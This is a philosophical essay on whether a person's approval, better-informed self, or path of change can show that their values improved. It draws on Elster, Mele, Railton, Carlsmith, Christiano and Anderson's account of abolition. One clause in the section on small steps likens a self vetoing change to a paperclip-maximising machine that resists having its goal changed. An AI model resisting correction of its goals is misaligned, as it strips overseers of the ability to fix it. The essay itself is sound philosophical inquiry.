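A thoroughly indoctrinated person has reasons too, and gives them sincerely. A recruit who has learned to venerate a cult's founder can explain at length why the founder deserves it. His approval of the change is very weak evidence that his values improved, because he would almost certainly have approved either way.

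Approving of a change afterwards can be very weak evidence that it was an improvement. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of people whose values improve approve of the change, as do 90% of people whose values get worse, and that the rest regret it. If we initially think a change is equally likely to be for better or worse, learning that the person approves raises the probability of an improvement from 50% to just over 51%. Learning that she regrets it would lower the probability to 33%, since regret is twice as common after a change for the worse. For approval to be better evidence, people whose values got worse would have to be much less likely to approve.

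### Sour grapes

People may also approve of their situation because they can't change it. Jon Elster called preferences formed this way "adaptive" and compared them to the fox deciding that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. As Howard explains, Elster was thinking of people who, when their options shrink, come without noticing to prefer something they can still have. Elster thought the fault lay in how the preference forms, so we can find it without first deciding which option is better.

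Elster also suggested distinguishing adaptation from learning by checking whether the preference reverses when the option returns. If someone lowered the branch and the fox happily ate the grapes, his earlier dislike of them came from adaptation rather than learning. This test can't be applied to the old clown, because nobody can give him his childhood again with his legs intact.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people living in severe deprivation. She described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. As Howard summarises her version, a preference is adaptive only if it is both formed in response to reduced options and for something worse than the alternatives. This definition works well for the village, because nearly everyone agrees that malnutrition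 is bad. In other cases, we would have to decide which condition is worse before deciding whose testimony to trust.

Many deaf adults say they are glad to be deaf. A critic who dismisses this as sour grapes because deafness is worse than hearing assumes the point in dispute. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), Barnes criticises the use of adaptive preferences to discount what disabled people say about their lives. She has also defended a "mere-difference" view of disability, which she discusses in her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*. On this view, a disability makes someone different from other people but doesn't by itself make her worse off.

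Harman takes a position between Barnes and the critic. She doesn't think deaf people who are glad to be deaf are deceiving themselves, since it is reasonable to be glad to be the person one has become. But for the same reason, she thinks their gladness doesn't show that deafness is no worse than hearing. Her argument is persuasive, provided we also apply it to hearing people. They too are attached to the lives they have, so their gladness that they can hear is no better as evidence.

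Even when we can trust what someone says about his own life, it may not settle what others owe him. Begon (2020) distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair has stopped caring that he can't get into the town library. He may be right that his life is going well, but the town should probably still build a ramp.

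### Ann, Beth and the history of a value

If approval is so easy to produce, perhaps we should ask how the change came about. In a well-known example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working academic who has come to love philosophy over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things and publishes less. Their dean wants another Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, thinks over her values and fully approves of them.

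The two women now have the same values, but Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in working as she does and Beth isn't. He argues more generally that people's histories affect whether they are morally responsible for what they do. Harry Frankfurt disagreed, because he thought moral responsibility depends on whether a person identifies with her desires, however she came to have them.

A change doesn't seem to need the right kind of history to be an improvement, though someone might use Mele's example, which concerns autonomy and responsibility, to argue that it does. Suppose the brainwashers had removed Beth's contempt for foreigners and given her Ann's kindness. They would have wronged her badly, but she would still be kinder than before, and her foreign neighbours would have reason to be pleased. A good history doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since someone can arrive at terrible values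 after years of patient reading and argument.

The right kind of history is also hard to define. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, observes that if culture, family and friends hadn't shaped our values, we might not have any. So the test can't be freedom from outside influence. Mele's answer is roughly that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. Most teachers don't do this to their students, but small children have little of that capacity, and someone has to give them their first values.

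The history of a value matters more when we are deciding how much to trust a person's approval of it. Beth would have approved of whatever the brainwashers gave her, even a love of bottle tops, so her approval is not evidence that philosophy is valuable. Ann stayed with philosophy through years of dull seminars, when she could have lost interest and left. Her approval is better evidence that philosophy is worth the effort, though she may have got used to it, or be reluctant to admit that she wasted those years.

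### Do people see improvement that isn't there?

People's sense of having improved may be unreliable even when nobody has brainwashed them. Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From chump to champ*, found in several studies that people were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present ones. Many of them might really have improved, so one study also used ratings people had made at the earlier time. Those ratings showed no improvement, but people looking back still thought they had improved. They also believed they had improved more than their siblings and acquaintances had over the same period.

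Wilson and Ross think that people criticise their old selves to feel good about their present ones. Another possible explanation is that virtues are more common than faults, but faults are more varied. If so, a trait that someone shares with her earlier self will usually be a virtue, and one that sets her earlier self apart will more often be a fault. Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024) build a model on this idea in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*. It predicts that people will think well of what they share with their past selves and less well of what has changed, even if they have no wish to flatter themselves.

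The effect may also appear only after enough time has passed. A student project, *Change Over Time*, found that people looking back three and a half months rated their past and present selves equally. All this research concerns personal qualities in general, so it doesn't show how people judge changes in their values specifically.

People who approve of a change sometimes say that they have finally become who they really are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to see a change as revealing someone's "true self" when they think the change is morally good. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans. The original studies had 130 and 201 participants.

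In the first study, participants read short descriptions of someone very different from them who had changed. Some changes were morally good, some were bad and some were neutral, such as a new preference for cats over dogs. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. When the change concerned alcoholism, 65% attributed a good change to the true self, but only 35% attributed a bad one to it. On average, participants chose the true self for 2.7 of four good changes and 2.1 of four bad ones. In a story about a boss, however, more people attributed the bad change to the true self than attributed the good change to it.

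The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Some people in the stories became religious or patriotic, for example, while others gave up sexism or began to care about global warming. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much they saw each change as the person's true self emerging.

| | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
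|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservative participants | 5.6 | 6.6 |

The two groups differed much more than in the original study, perhaps partly because American politics had become more divided. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue that the same tendency affects other judgements, such as whether someone is weak-willed.

These studies asked about imaginary strangers, and people may know more about their own changes than they can learn from a two-sentence description of someone else. But when Lee and Feldman asked participants directly how morally good the true self is, they rated their own at 83 out of 100 on average and the average person's at 72. So when a convert says she has become her true self, she may just be restating her approval of the change. Someone who went from liberal to conservative could say this, and so could someone who went the other way.

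### When approval deserves some weight

Approval is better evidence when the person has known both conditions. John Stuart Mill trusted people who had experienced both of two pleasures to say which was better. The women in Nussbaum's village had known only one condition, as has someone who grew up in a cult. People who have lived through a change have known both, but they may misremember what they were like before it. An old diary can help, especially if it records what the writer enjoyed about a life she now looks down on.

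It also matters whether she could have rejected the change. If members of a group can leave without losing their friends or their income, those who dislike what they are becoming will tend to go. Suppose that, as a result, only 40% of people whose values get worse end up approving, instead of 90%. Then a member's approval raises the probability of an improvement from 50% to 70%, whereas with the 90% figure it barely raised it. But, as with the music lovers, we also need to hear from the people who left.

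Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, recommends asking people why they think a change made their lives better. If a mother's main reason is that otherwise she wouldn't have her son, we learn that she loves him but little about whether she chose well. If she can say what she gained, what she gave up and what her life might have been like without children, her opinion deserves more trust. The same is true of a convert who can explain what was attractive about her old values and what she misses.

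Someone who gave up heavy drinking ten years ago may meet all these conditions. She remembers both lives, passes several bars on her way home and can say what she misses about drinking. Howard's comparison also supports her approval of the change, because people who go back to heavy drinking often wish they hadn't. She could still be wrong, but her approval seems to deserve more weight than Beth's.

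The slaveholder's son is also in a fairly good position to judge his change of mind. He has lived in both households, he could go home at any time, and his new views may cost him his inheritance. The young abolitionist who came to support slavery may also have known both households and been free to leave, but he has more to gain from his new views, which is a reason to trust the slaveholder's son more. However, neither has ever been a slave, so neither knows both of the conditions that matter most.

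## Can the standard be what a better-informed self would want?

We can ask what the slaveholder's son and the young abolitionist would each want if he knew what slavery is like for a slave. Many philosophers have proposed that the standard is what a person would value if she knew more, imagined things better or thought them through. A change in her values is then an improvement if it brings them closer to what she would value under those conditions. Philosophers call such theories idealising accounts, or full-information accounts when the main condition is knowledge.

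Views that use this standard appeal especially to people who doubt that anything is valuable apart from what someone cares about, because they still allow that what someone cares about can be a mistake. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has found the view attractive, imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. If he found out, he would stop caring about its happiness. We can call his present concern a mistake because it depends on a false belief about the puppy, without claiming that he has missed a truth about value.

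### From Mill's judges to Railton's adviser

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test for comparing pleasures. Under this test, if someone is fully acquainted with two options and prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being, whatever else is true of it. Mill's judges could be other people. Someone who had never read poetry could ask people who knew both poetry and card games, but their answer would help her only if her tastes were like theirs. Most later versions avoid this problem by asking what the person herself would want if she knew more.

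Richard Brandt's 1979 version tests desires through what he called "cognitive psychotherapy". As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody may praise her, reward her or tell her what is good, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the result. If a desire wouldn't survive this process, it is irrational; otherwise it is rational. Suppose that whenever Kate longed for another award, she pictured how flat she felt after the last one. If this would eventually make the longing fade, Brandt would count the longing as irrational from the start.

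Some desires are so deeply ingrained that no amount of information would change them, and Brandt accepted that these count as rational. Sennett finds it hard to believe that the desire to drink is rational in an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job and knows exactly why. He suggests that a desire that facts don't affect might be neither rational nor irrational.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and is flawless at choosing means to his ends. What A+ wants for himself may be of no use to A. For example, A+ doesn't want more information, because he already has it all. Railton instead asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to be in A's position.

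Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated and doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even knowing how unappealing Lonnie would find them. If Lonnie's craving for milk gave way to a thirst for water, his wants would have moved closer to what is good for him.

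Railton's version handles the alcoholic better than Brandt's. Even if no amount of information would remove the craving, the alcoholic's fully informed self may want him to be rid of it. Railton can therefore count losing the craving as an improvement.

Railton also thinks people's wants tend to improve in this way without an imaginary adviser. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, happens to want clear fluids and soon feels better after drinking them. Acting on a want that suits one's real interests tends to be satisfying, so experience can gradually bring people's wants closer to their interests. Kate's disappointment with her awards may have worked like this.

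Lewis's 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Sobel notes that these conditions require only a completely accurate imagination, not knowledge of every fact. To judge a life of research, for example, a woman would have to imagine correctly what it would be like for her, but she wouldn't have to know all of chemistry. Lewis also asks who "we" are. If the word covers only people psychologically like the speaker, the standard could differ between groups.

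Michael Smith (1989) offers a theory of moral rightness, whereas Lewis's theory concerns value in general. Smith hoped for a standard that everyone shares, and in *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If so, the slaveholder's son and the young abolitionist have the same ideal to approach, and at most one of them is approaching it. But this convergence is only a prediction, since nobody has ever met a fully rational person. Smith was encouraged that moral arguments sometimes end in agreement, though people who reach agreement often had much in common to begin with. Street's coherent eccentrics, who make no factual or logical mistake, would presumably not converge with anyone.

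### Can one mind compare many lives?

Mill's judges had to know only two pleasures, but a fully informed adviser has to know what every life open to the person would be like. Sobel argued in 1994 that this may be impossible, and the philosopher Connie Rosati published similar doubts a year later.

*Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer gwern, sets out Sobel's argument as a choice between two kinds of adviser. One lives each possible life in turn and remembers them all, but her memories change what the later lives are like. In one of Sobel's examples, someone who remembers many first kisses can't find out what the next would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. The other adviser forgets each life before starting the next, so she experiences each one as its owner would. But she may also judge each one as its owner would, and her judgements of different lives can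 conflict.

This second adviser might add little in the case of the woman choosing between research and family. From inside each life, the adviser would give the same scores as the self who leads it. We already had those scores and wanted the adviser to tell us what to do about them.

Rosati's version of the problem concerns the adviser's character. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, explains it by contrasting a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. Whether a person eats liquorice or peach ice cream makes no difference to her later tastes. But to fully appreciate either a life of sympathetic attention to other people or a life of resolute obtuseness, she has to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would be so chameleon-like that she might have no personality of her own, and then it is unclear what would make her prefer one to the other.

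Norlin replies that Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her objections apply only if the adviser must know everything about the options. They might not apply to an adviser who knew as much as the person herself could know.

Other defenders also lower the requirements. According to gwern, Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, much as people accept rough rankings of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that the adviser need not adopt the viewpoint of each life, because she could judge a life from facts about it. A commenter on the post proposes that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. Railton allows that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case more than one is best.

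These replies seem good enough to answer the charge that the theory is incoherent. Real people compare quite different lives without having lived them all, and nobody needs a perfect adviser to know that Lonnie shouldn't drink the milk. But an imperfect adviser who allows for ties will most often fail to rank pairs like research and family, where we most need help.

### Why listen to the adviser?

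Even clear advice from a better-informed self may mean little to the person who receives it. In Norlin's account of Rosati's argument, a woman often points out her friends' faults. Her better-informed self has to understand how the friends feel, which requires empathy, and so may want her to stop. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, this may move her no more than a chocolate-hater would be moved by hearing that a chocolate-loving version of herself wanted her to order chocolate pie.

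In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to a kinder adviser. This answer is weaker if she is proud of being blunt.

Railton's adviser also has to want the right things *for* the person he advises. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an adviser who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his less informed self. We would conclude that the adviser was perverse, not that hard work was good for his less informed self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is what the theory was supposed to define.

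Shemmer also describes an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that his new information permits but doesn't require. He now wants his ignorant self to convert too, although that would be unreasonable from the ignorant self's point of view. Shemmer proposes that an adviser should give only advice that he could in principle justify, if not to the person he is advising, then to somebody she has good reason to trust. This excludes the convert's advice. It also requires an adviser to have a reason he can offer, beyond the fact that he wants something.

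### Why improve the desires at all?

In 2005 David Enoch asked what justifies idealising. If someone wants to know the time, it makes sense to check that her watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch *made* it whatever time it showed, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it isn't clear why we should correct the desires before consulting them. If we correct them to make them more accurate, we seem to be assuming that something was already good for her.

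Sobel replies that there is something to get right, namely what the options are like. He compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she hasn't just brushed her teeth, so that she reacts only to the ice cream. They don't need to know in advance which flavour should win, or believe that any flavour is best apart from her liking it. Sobel thinks an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage unlike the one they would have.

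Enoch answered Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's argument seems convincing as a defence of giving people information, but it doesn't justify the other improvements theorists often want to make, such as calm, empathy or consistency. Someone may want revenge while she is furious and not want it an hour later, although she pictures it equally accurately both times. What she wants when calm is no more responsive to what revenge would be like. If we prefer it anyway, we need a different reason, and the most natural one is that revenge is a bad idea.

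Railton could accept more of Enoch's comparison than Sobel does. He thinks facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus wants them for Lonnie because of those facts. Similarly, he says, a perfectly informed physicist might put the chance of a certain rate of decay in a uranium sample at one in five, but her estimate doesn't determine how the uranium behaves. So Lonnie-Plus does resemble a watch with a good battery. But it's easy to say which facts matter in Lonnie's case, because he already cares about feeling well. It can be harder when two final ends conflict, since the facts about a person may include strong tendencies towards both.

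### Which procedure, and in what order?

Carlsmith's objections begin with how different a fully informed person would be from anyone we know. Holding all that information would take an enormously larger mind, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate machinery that computes something he has no concept of, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have discovered something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about. He can't work out which from the fact that he would agree with it if he became it, because he would agree in either case.

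The order in which someone learns things might also affect what she ends up valuing. Suppose we could score a woman's concern for other people from 0 to 100, and she starts at 50. Reading a persuasive novel about the joys of selfishness would halve her score, and a month of volunteering in a hospice would move it halfway to 100.

| | Start | After the first experience | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
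| Novel, then hospice | 50 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Hospice, then novel | 50 | 75 | 37.5 |

She has the same two experiences either way, but ends up more altruistic than she began in one case and less so in the other. Repeating the experiences doesn't help, because if she kept alternating between them, her altruism would swing between about 33 and 67 for ever.

Real people may be less impressionable than this, and a defender could say that being swayed by whatever came last is a bias that idealisation should remove. We might average the two results, which would put her back at 50. But averaging is itself a procedure, and someone who thinks the hospice taught her more than the novel will object to giving them equal weight. Railton, who saw the difficulty, suggested we could work out what a fully informed person would want by adding one limited change of belief at a time, provided the order makes no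 difference in the end, which he called "a big 'if'".

We therefore need to choose a procedure, and Carlsmith considers what that choice could be based on. Facts about the world don't seem to determine it. We can't learn from them, for example, how much a person should trust a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. In physics we can find out which habits of reasoning tend to give correct answers, but an idealiser who thinks the procedure *creates* the correct answer has no independent answer to check the procedure against.

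The right procedure could be whichever one the person's present attitudes favor. That is in the spirit of the theory, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value. Her preferred method may also be a bad one. Some people would happily choose to settle their beliefs early and never hear another argument, and if their present attitudes determine the right procedure, we can't say that they have made a mistake.

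It would be circular to reject that method on the grounds that she wouldn't choose it if she were better informed and more reflective, because we would be using an idealised self to decide how to idealise. We could instead require only that a procedure produce someone who approves of it, but nearly any procedure can do that, including the one Beth's brainwashers used.

Carlsmith's last worry is about passivity. Suppose a woman has become fully informed and asks herself what she should do. On a simple version of the theory, she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. Since she already is, she has no better-informed self to consult and must decide for herself. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values through such decisions, and that imagined better selves can advise them but not command them. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out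 to be a villain, Carlsmith thought the friend would be free to reject that self.

Someone who accepts all this can still use the method where different procedures give the same answer, just as some people are clearly bald even though "bald" has no exact boundary. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things, so it would be a mistake for him to start. By this looser standard, a change is an improvement if a wide range of reasonable procedures would support it. Deciding which procedures are reasonable still takes judgement, but people who disagree about the details can often agree that brainwashing isn't reasonable.

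### Small steps, each approved by the last

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, has suggested a way to use idealisation without describing a perfect self in advance. A person starts with an improvement she already trusts, such as being free from urgent danger and having time to think. Her slightly better-placed self then chooses the next improvement, and so on. Because each self judges only the next one, she never has to judge a mind vastly larger than her own.

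Sensible people often proceed this way. Someone who is exhausted postpones a hard decision until she has slept, and after sleeping she may decide to ask a friend. Christiano offers the idea as a rule of thumb, not a definition of what is good. He expects it to become less useful once the obvious problems are fixed and people have to ask which further improvements are best. He also concedes that even simple steps can favour one of a person's conflicting values over another. A year of peace and quiet, for instance, might strengthen a woman's love of contemplation and weaken her ambition.

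A person can approve of each small change in her values and still end up with values her original self would abhor. Suppose a woman's concern for strangers is 60 out of 100. At each stage, she will accept a shift of 2 points if it seems to come from careful thinking. At the start, she would be horrified to become someone below 20. After approving 21 downward shifts, she is at 18, and she may now see her original self as sentimental.

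We could prevent this by giving the first self a veto over where the chain ends, but the veto would protect that self's errors as well as its values. Before he met any abolitionists, the slaveholder's son might have vetoed becoming one. If he had foreseen where his first honest conversation would lead, he might have refused to have it, just as the paperclip machine resists having its goal changed.

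Shemmer's requirement suggests a better safeguard. Each self could record what changed its mind, in terms that the first self could follow. The slaveholder's son could write that he had believed the people on his father's estate were contented until he heard a mother describe the sale of her children. His earlier self could understand this and check it. The woman whose concern for strangers fell to 18 might find that in several entries she had written only that caring had come to seem less important. Those are the steps to re-examine, although some real discoveries may be hard to explain to a beginner.

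Being able to persuade the first self isn't quite enough either, because a skilled speaker might talk her into anything. Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion counts for less if it would have worked whatever its content. This is a sensible caution about skilled speakers, but it would also cast doubt on some harmless attachments. For example, people tend to love the town they grew up in, though most would have loved a different town just as much had they grown up there.

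### What more information can settle

Suppose one slaveholder thinks that slaves hardly mind being separated from their children. Better information would correct him, and if he came to want slavery abolished as a result, the change would be an improvement by almost any version of the theory. A second slaveholder knows that they mind terribly and doesn't care. Lewis would ask him to imagine their suffering accurately, and many people in his position might relent if they did. But a cruel man may also need to imagine suffering accurately in order to know how to hurt people.

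If the second slaveholder imagines everything correctly and is still unmoved, an idealiser can add empathy to the ideal conditions. The slaveholder's better self will then probably condemn slavery. But we would have to explain why his empathetic self is the better one, and he could reply that we chose it because we liked its answer. Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that things we find repulsive really are good for them. He would criticise such ends as immoral without denying that they are good for those people.

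The woman choosing between research and family has no such vice to correct. Information could still help her a lot, since she may be wrong about how much time she would spend applying for grants, or how she would feel about a noisy house. Her scores might change enough for both selves to prefer the same life. If they don't, she would still have to decide how much discovery matters compared with intimacy, even if she were calmer, had a better imagination and could think for a hundred years.

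## Can a change be judged better without a neutral standard?

A person who can't find an independent standard might still ask which values fit best with everything else she believes. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

### Making values fit together

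Suppose a woman believes that people must always keep their promises. She also thinks it would be right to miss a lunch she had promised to have with a friend to drive an injured cyclist to hospital. She trusts this judgement more than the principle, so she amends the principle to allow breaking a promise to prevent a much greater harm. Then she notices that she often cancels promised visits to her uncle when something more amusing comes up, and has never thought this wrong. The amended principle doesn't allow it, and this time she keeps the principle and changes her mind about the visits. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree. In the wide version, which John Rawls described in 1971, she also has to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, rather than only making her existing views consistent.

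A terrible set of values can also fit together. A slaveholder might believe that God has set some people over others and that Africans need masters. If a neighbour's savage whippings shocked him, he might decide that masters owe their slaves restraint. His values would then fit together better, even though he still owned people. He could consider the abolitionists' arguments too, but he would judge how plausible they are by what he already believes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that something like this happened in the United States. White abolitionists and defenders of slavery shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises, so reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour the abolitionists.

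The slaveholder can't decide which change to make just by wanting his values to be consistent. Suppose he comes to respect the slave who runs his household, and can't reconcile this with his belief that Africans need masters. He could become more consistent either by giving up the belief or by training himself to stop respecting her. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* proposes also checking how far biases have influenced a person's intuitions. The slaveholder would then have grounds to suspect his belief because it makes him rich, but he would still need a way to find out whether it was false.

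### Judging the move from one outlook to another

Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, thinks the search for a neutral standard is often a mistake. Such a standard would need criteria that both sides have to accept and that are enough to show who is right, and deep moral disputes seem to have none. Taylor suggests looking instead at how a person gets from one outlook to the other. We may be able to show that moving from X to Y is a gain without first rating X and Y separately.

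His simplest example is about eyesight. A man walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes and looks carefully, and the elephant is still there. He trusts the second look more than the first because he knows that rubbing his eyes and looking again tends to reduce error, even though a pink elephant is no more likely than it was a minute ago.

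Taylor thinks moral insight can work the same way. Pete screams at his parents, bullies his younger siblings and constantly feels cheated. He later realises that he had been assuming, without quite putting it into words, that the eldest child is owed more. Once he sees the assumption clearly he can't accept it, and his resentment fades. Pete is confident that he has improved because he reached his new view by clearing up a confusion. It is hard to imagine him returning to his old view by clearing up another one.

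Taylor takes another kind of comparison from Alasdair MacIntyre, who was writing about science. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, so they couldn't explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. They searched for whatever was pushing it. Galileo's view was that continued motion needs no explanation, which solves the problem and explains why the Aristotelians never found what was pushing the ball. An Aristotelian can't explain Galileo's failures equally well. So MacIntyre compares two theories partly by how well each explains the other, including its difficulties.

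Something similar can happen even when an outlook's supporters see no difficulty in it. Taylor discusses a mid-eighteenth-century public execution in which the authorities tortured a man to death for parricide. The spectators thought pain mattered, but they also thought a punishment had to undo the crime and restore a cosmic order, so a horrible crime called for a horrible punishment. If people have good reason to stop believing in that order, their concern about pain no longer has to give way to it. Taylor admits that this can't fully explain why such executions ended. The argument also depends on whether people were right to give up the old picture of the cosmos, but that is at least partly a question about how the world works.

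These arguments establish only that Y is better than X. A third outlook might be better than both, and someone who never held X may have no reason to adopt Y. Taylor also accepts that some disputes between very different cultures may have no rational solution.

### How Britain turned against the slave trade

Anderson has used the abolition of slavery to show how a whole society can improve its values. If we call abolition progress because slavery is wrong, we assume what a defender of slavery denies, and he can call it a decline by assuming that slavery is right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes to avoid this problem by evaluating how the change came about. If people changed their norms because they learned something, we have reason to believe that the new norms are better. She thinks people can learn this way by reducing bias and through "experiments in living",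 in which they try out different rules and see whether they can live with them.

In the early 1780s most Britons accepted the slave trade as a necessary evil. Anderson begins one of her lectures with John Newton, a slave trader who, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about his work. He came to see it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. In 1787 a small group including Thomas Clarkson and Granville Sharp founded a society to abolish it. They published testimony about conditions on the ships and in the West Indies, and held meetings around the country. Supporters stopped buying sugar, and hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

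According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Anderson's explanation of why people like Newton took so long starts with power. Someone who can force others to do what he wants easily confuses what he wants with what is right, because nobody is in a position to correct him. He bends the facts or the principles to suit himself, often without realising it. Many of Anderson's examples come from France and the United States, where people defended slavery, or its gradual removal, at length.

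One of these biases concerned how slaves felt. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were contented and better off than wage workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in numbers asking to be enslaved. This shows that the slaveholders' claim was false without relying on a moral premise, because the claim was about which life people would prefer, and the people who knew slavery best kept risking their lives to escape it.

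Another bias affected what people could imagine. The French philosopher Condorcet opposed slavery but wanted to keep most slaves enslaved for decades longer. He imagined newly freed slaves taking revenge on their masters and the plantation economy collapsing, and thought the masters could meanwhile teach slaves to handle freedom. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights at once because he considered withholding them a violation. Anderson thinks this difference shows his bias. Slaves who freed themselves or fought as soldiers provided evidence against the idea that slaves weren't ready for freedom.

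Bias also shaped how white observers interpreted the results of emancipation. They saw freed people working shorter hours and plantations producing less, and they blamed laziness. But the freed people were growing food for themselves instead of sugar for export, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. Many of their critics admired men who worked for themselves, but failed to notice that the freed people were trying to do the same. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) compares what happened in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In each place, freed people disputed the terms of their work. They ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them, and partly corrected racist perceptions of them.

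Anderson doubts that argument alone could have done this, because powerful people can listen politely and carry on as before. Boycotts, escapes and mass petitions made that harder. She compares such methods to a double-blind drug trial, which counteracts wishful thinking. A trial can still give the wrong answer, but we should trust it more than a doctor who just asks his patients whether they feel better.

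### Did Britons learn that slavery was wrong?

Tam argues that this account doesn't fit Britain very well. Most of the campaigners there were white. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote influential books, but they were a small minority in the movement. The trade's British defenders also mostly avoided moral questions and talked about the national economy, so campaigners had fewer bad moral arguments to expose. Tam thinks the public already knew that slavery was evil and did nothing because doing nothing was normal. In Tam's view, campaigners moved them by appealing to national honour and persuading them to be ashamed of what Britain was doing.

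If Tam is right, many Britons mostly started acting on a value they already had, rather than acquiring a new one. That could still be an improvement, but national honour is a weak reason to think it was. Tam observes that a nation can choose to pride itself on prosperity or on humanity, and Britons who had prided themselves on prosperity might have defended the trade just as strongly. Shame is better evidence when it depends on something people have learned. Once readers who had vaguely regretted the trade learned what happened below deck, they had a reason to stop calling it necessary, and that reason didn't depend on being British.

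The way slavery ended also suggests that the old bias survived, because Parliament still seemed to give the owners' losses more weight than the slaves'. The 1833 act turned most slaves into "apprentices", who had to go on working for their former owners. It also set up a fund of £20 million, more than a third of the government's annual budget. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that this money was compensation for the slave-owners, though some of the apprentices imagined that it had bought their freedom.

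### Solving problems and learning from them

Philip Kitcher has a more general theory of how values can improve without any final goal. According to *Moral Progress* (Musschenga and Meynen, 2017), he thinks morality developed to deal with "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignore each other's interests and cooperation suffers. A rule against taking a neighbour's food, for example, makes people behave as if they cared about her even when they don't. Kitcher thinks we can call one moral code objectively better than another if it does this job better, without supposing that there are moral truths for it to match.

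Kitcher looks for situations that somebody resents. A solution is justified if everyone affected would endorse it were they fully informed and sympathetic to one another. He describes the result as "progress from" rather than "progress to", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*. A doctor can make a patient better without any idea of perfect health, and a society can get rid of a bad practice without knowing what an ideal society would be like.

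Rahel Jaeggi pays more attention to whether a society can learn from its problems. On her view, a society improves as it gets better at noticing and responding to them, and regresses when something blocks this learning. The philosopher Federico Bina quotes her remark that equal consideration, inclusion and democracy are not a goal but "a mode of operation, a process". Many American slave states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. Jaeggi could call these laws a block to learning, since they made it harder for the people who knew most about slavery to tell others about it.

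### Converts in opposite directions

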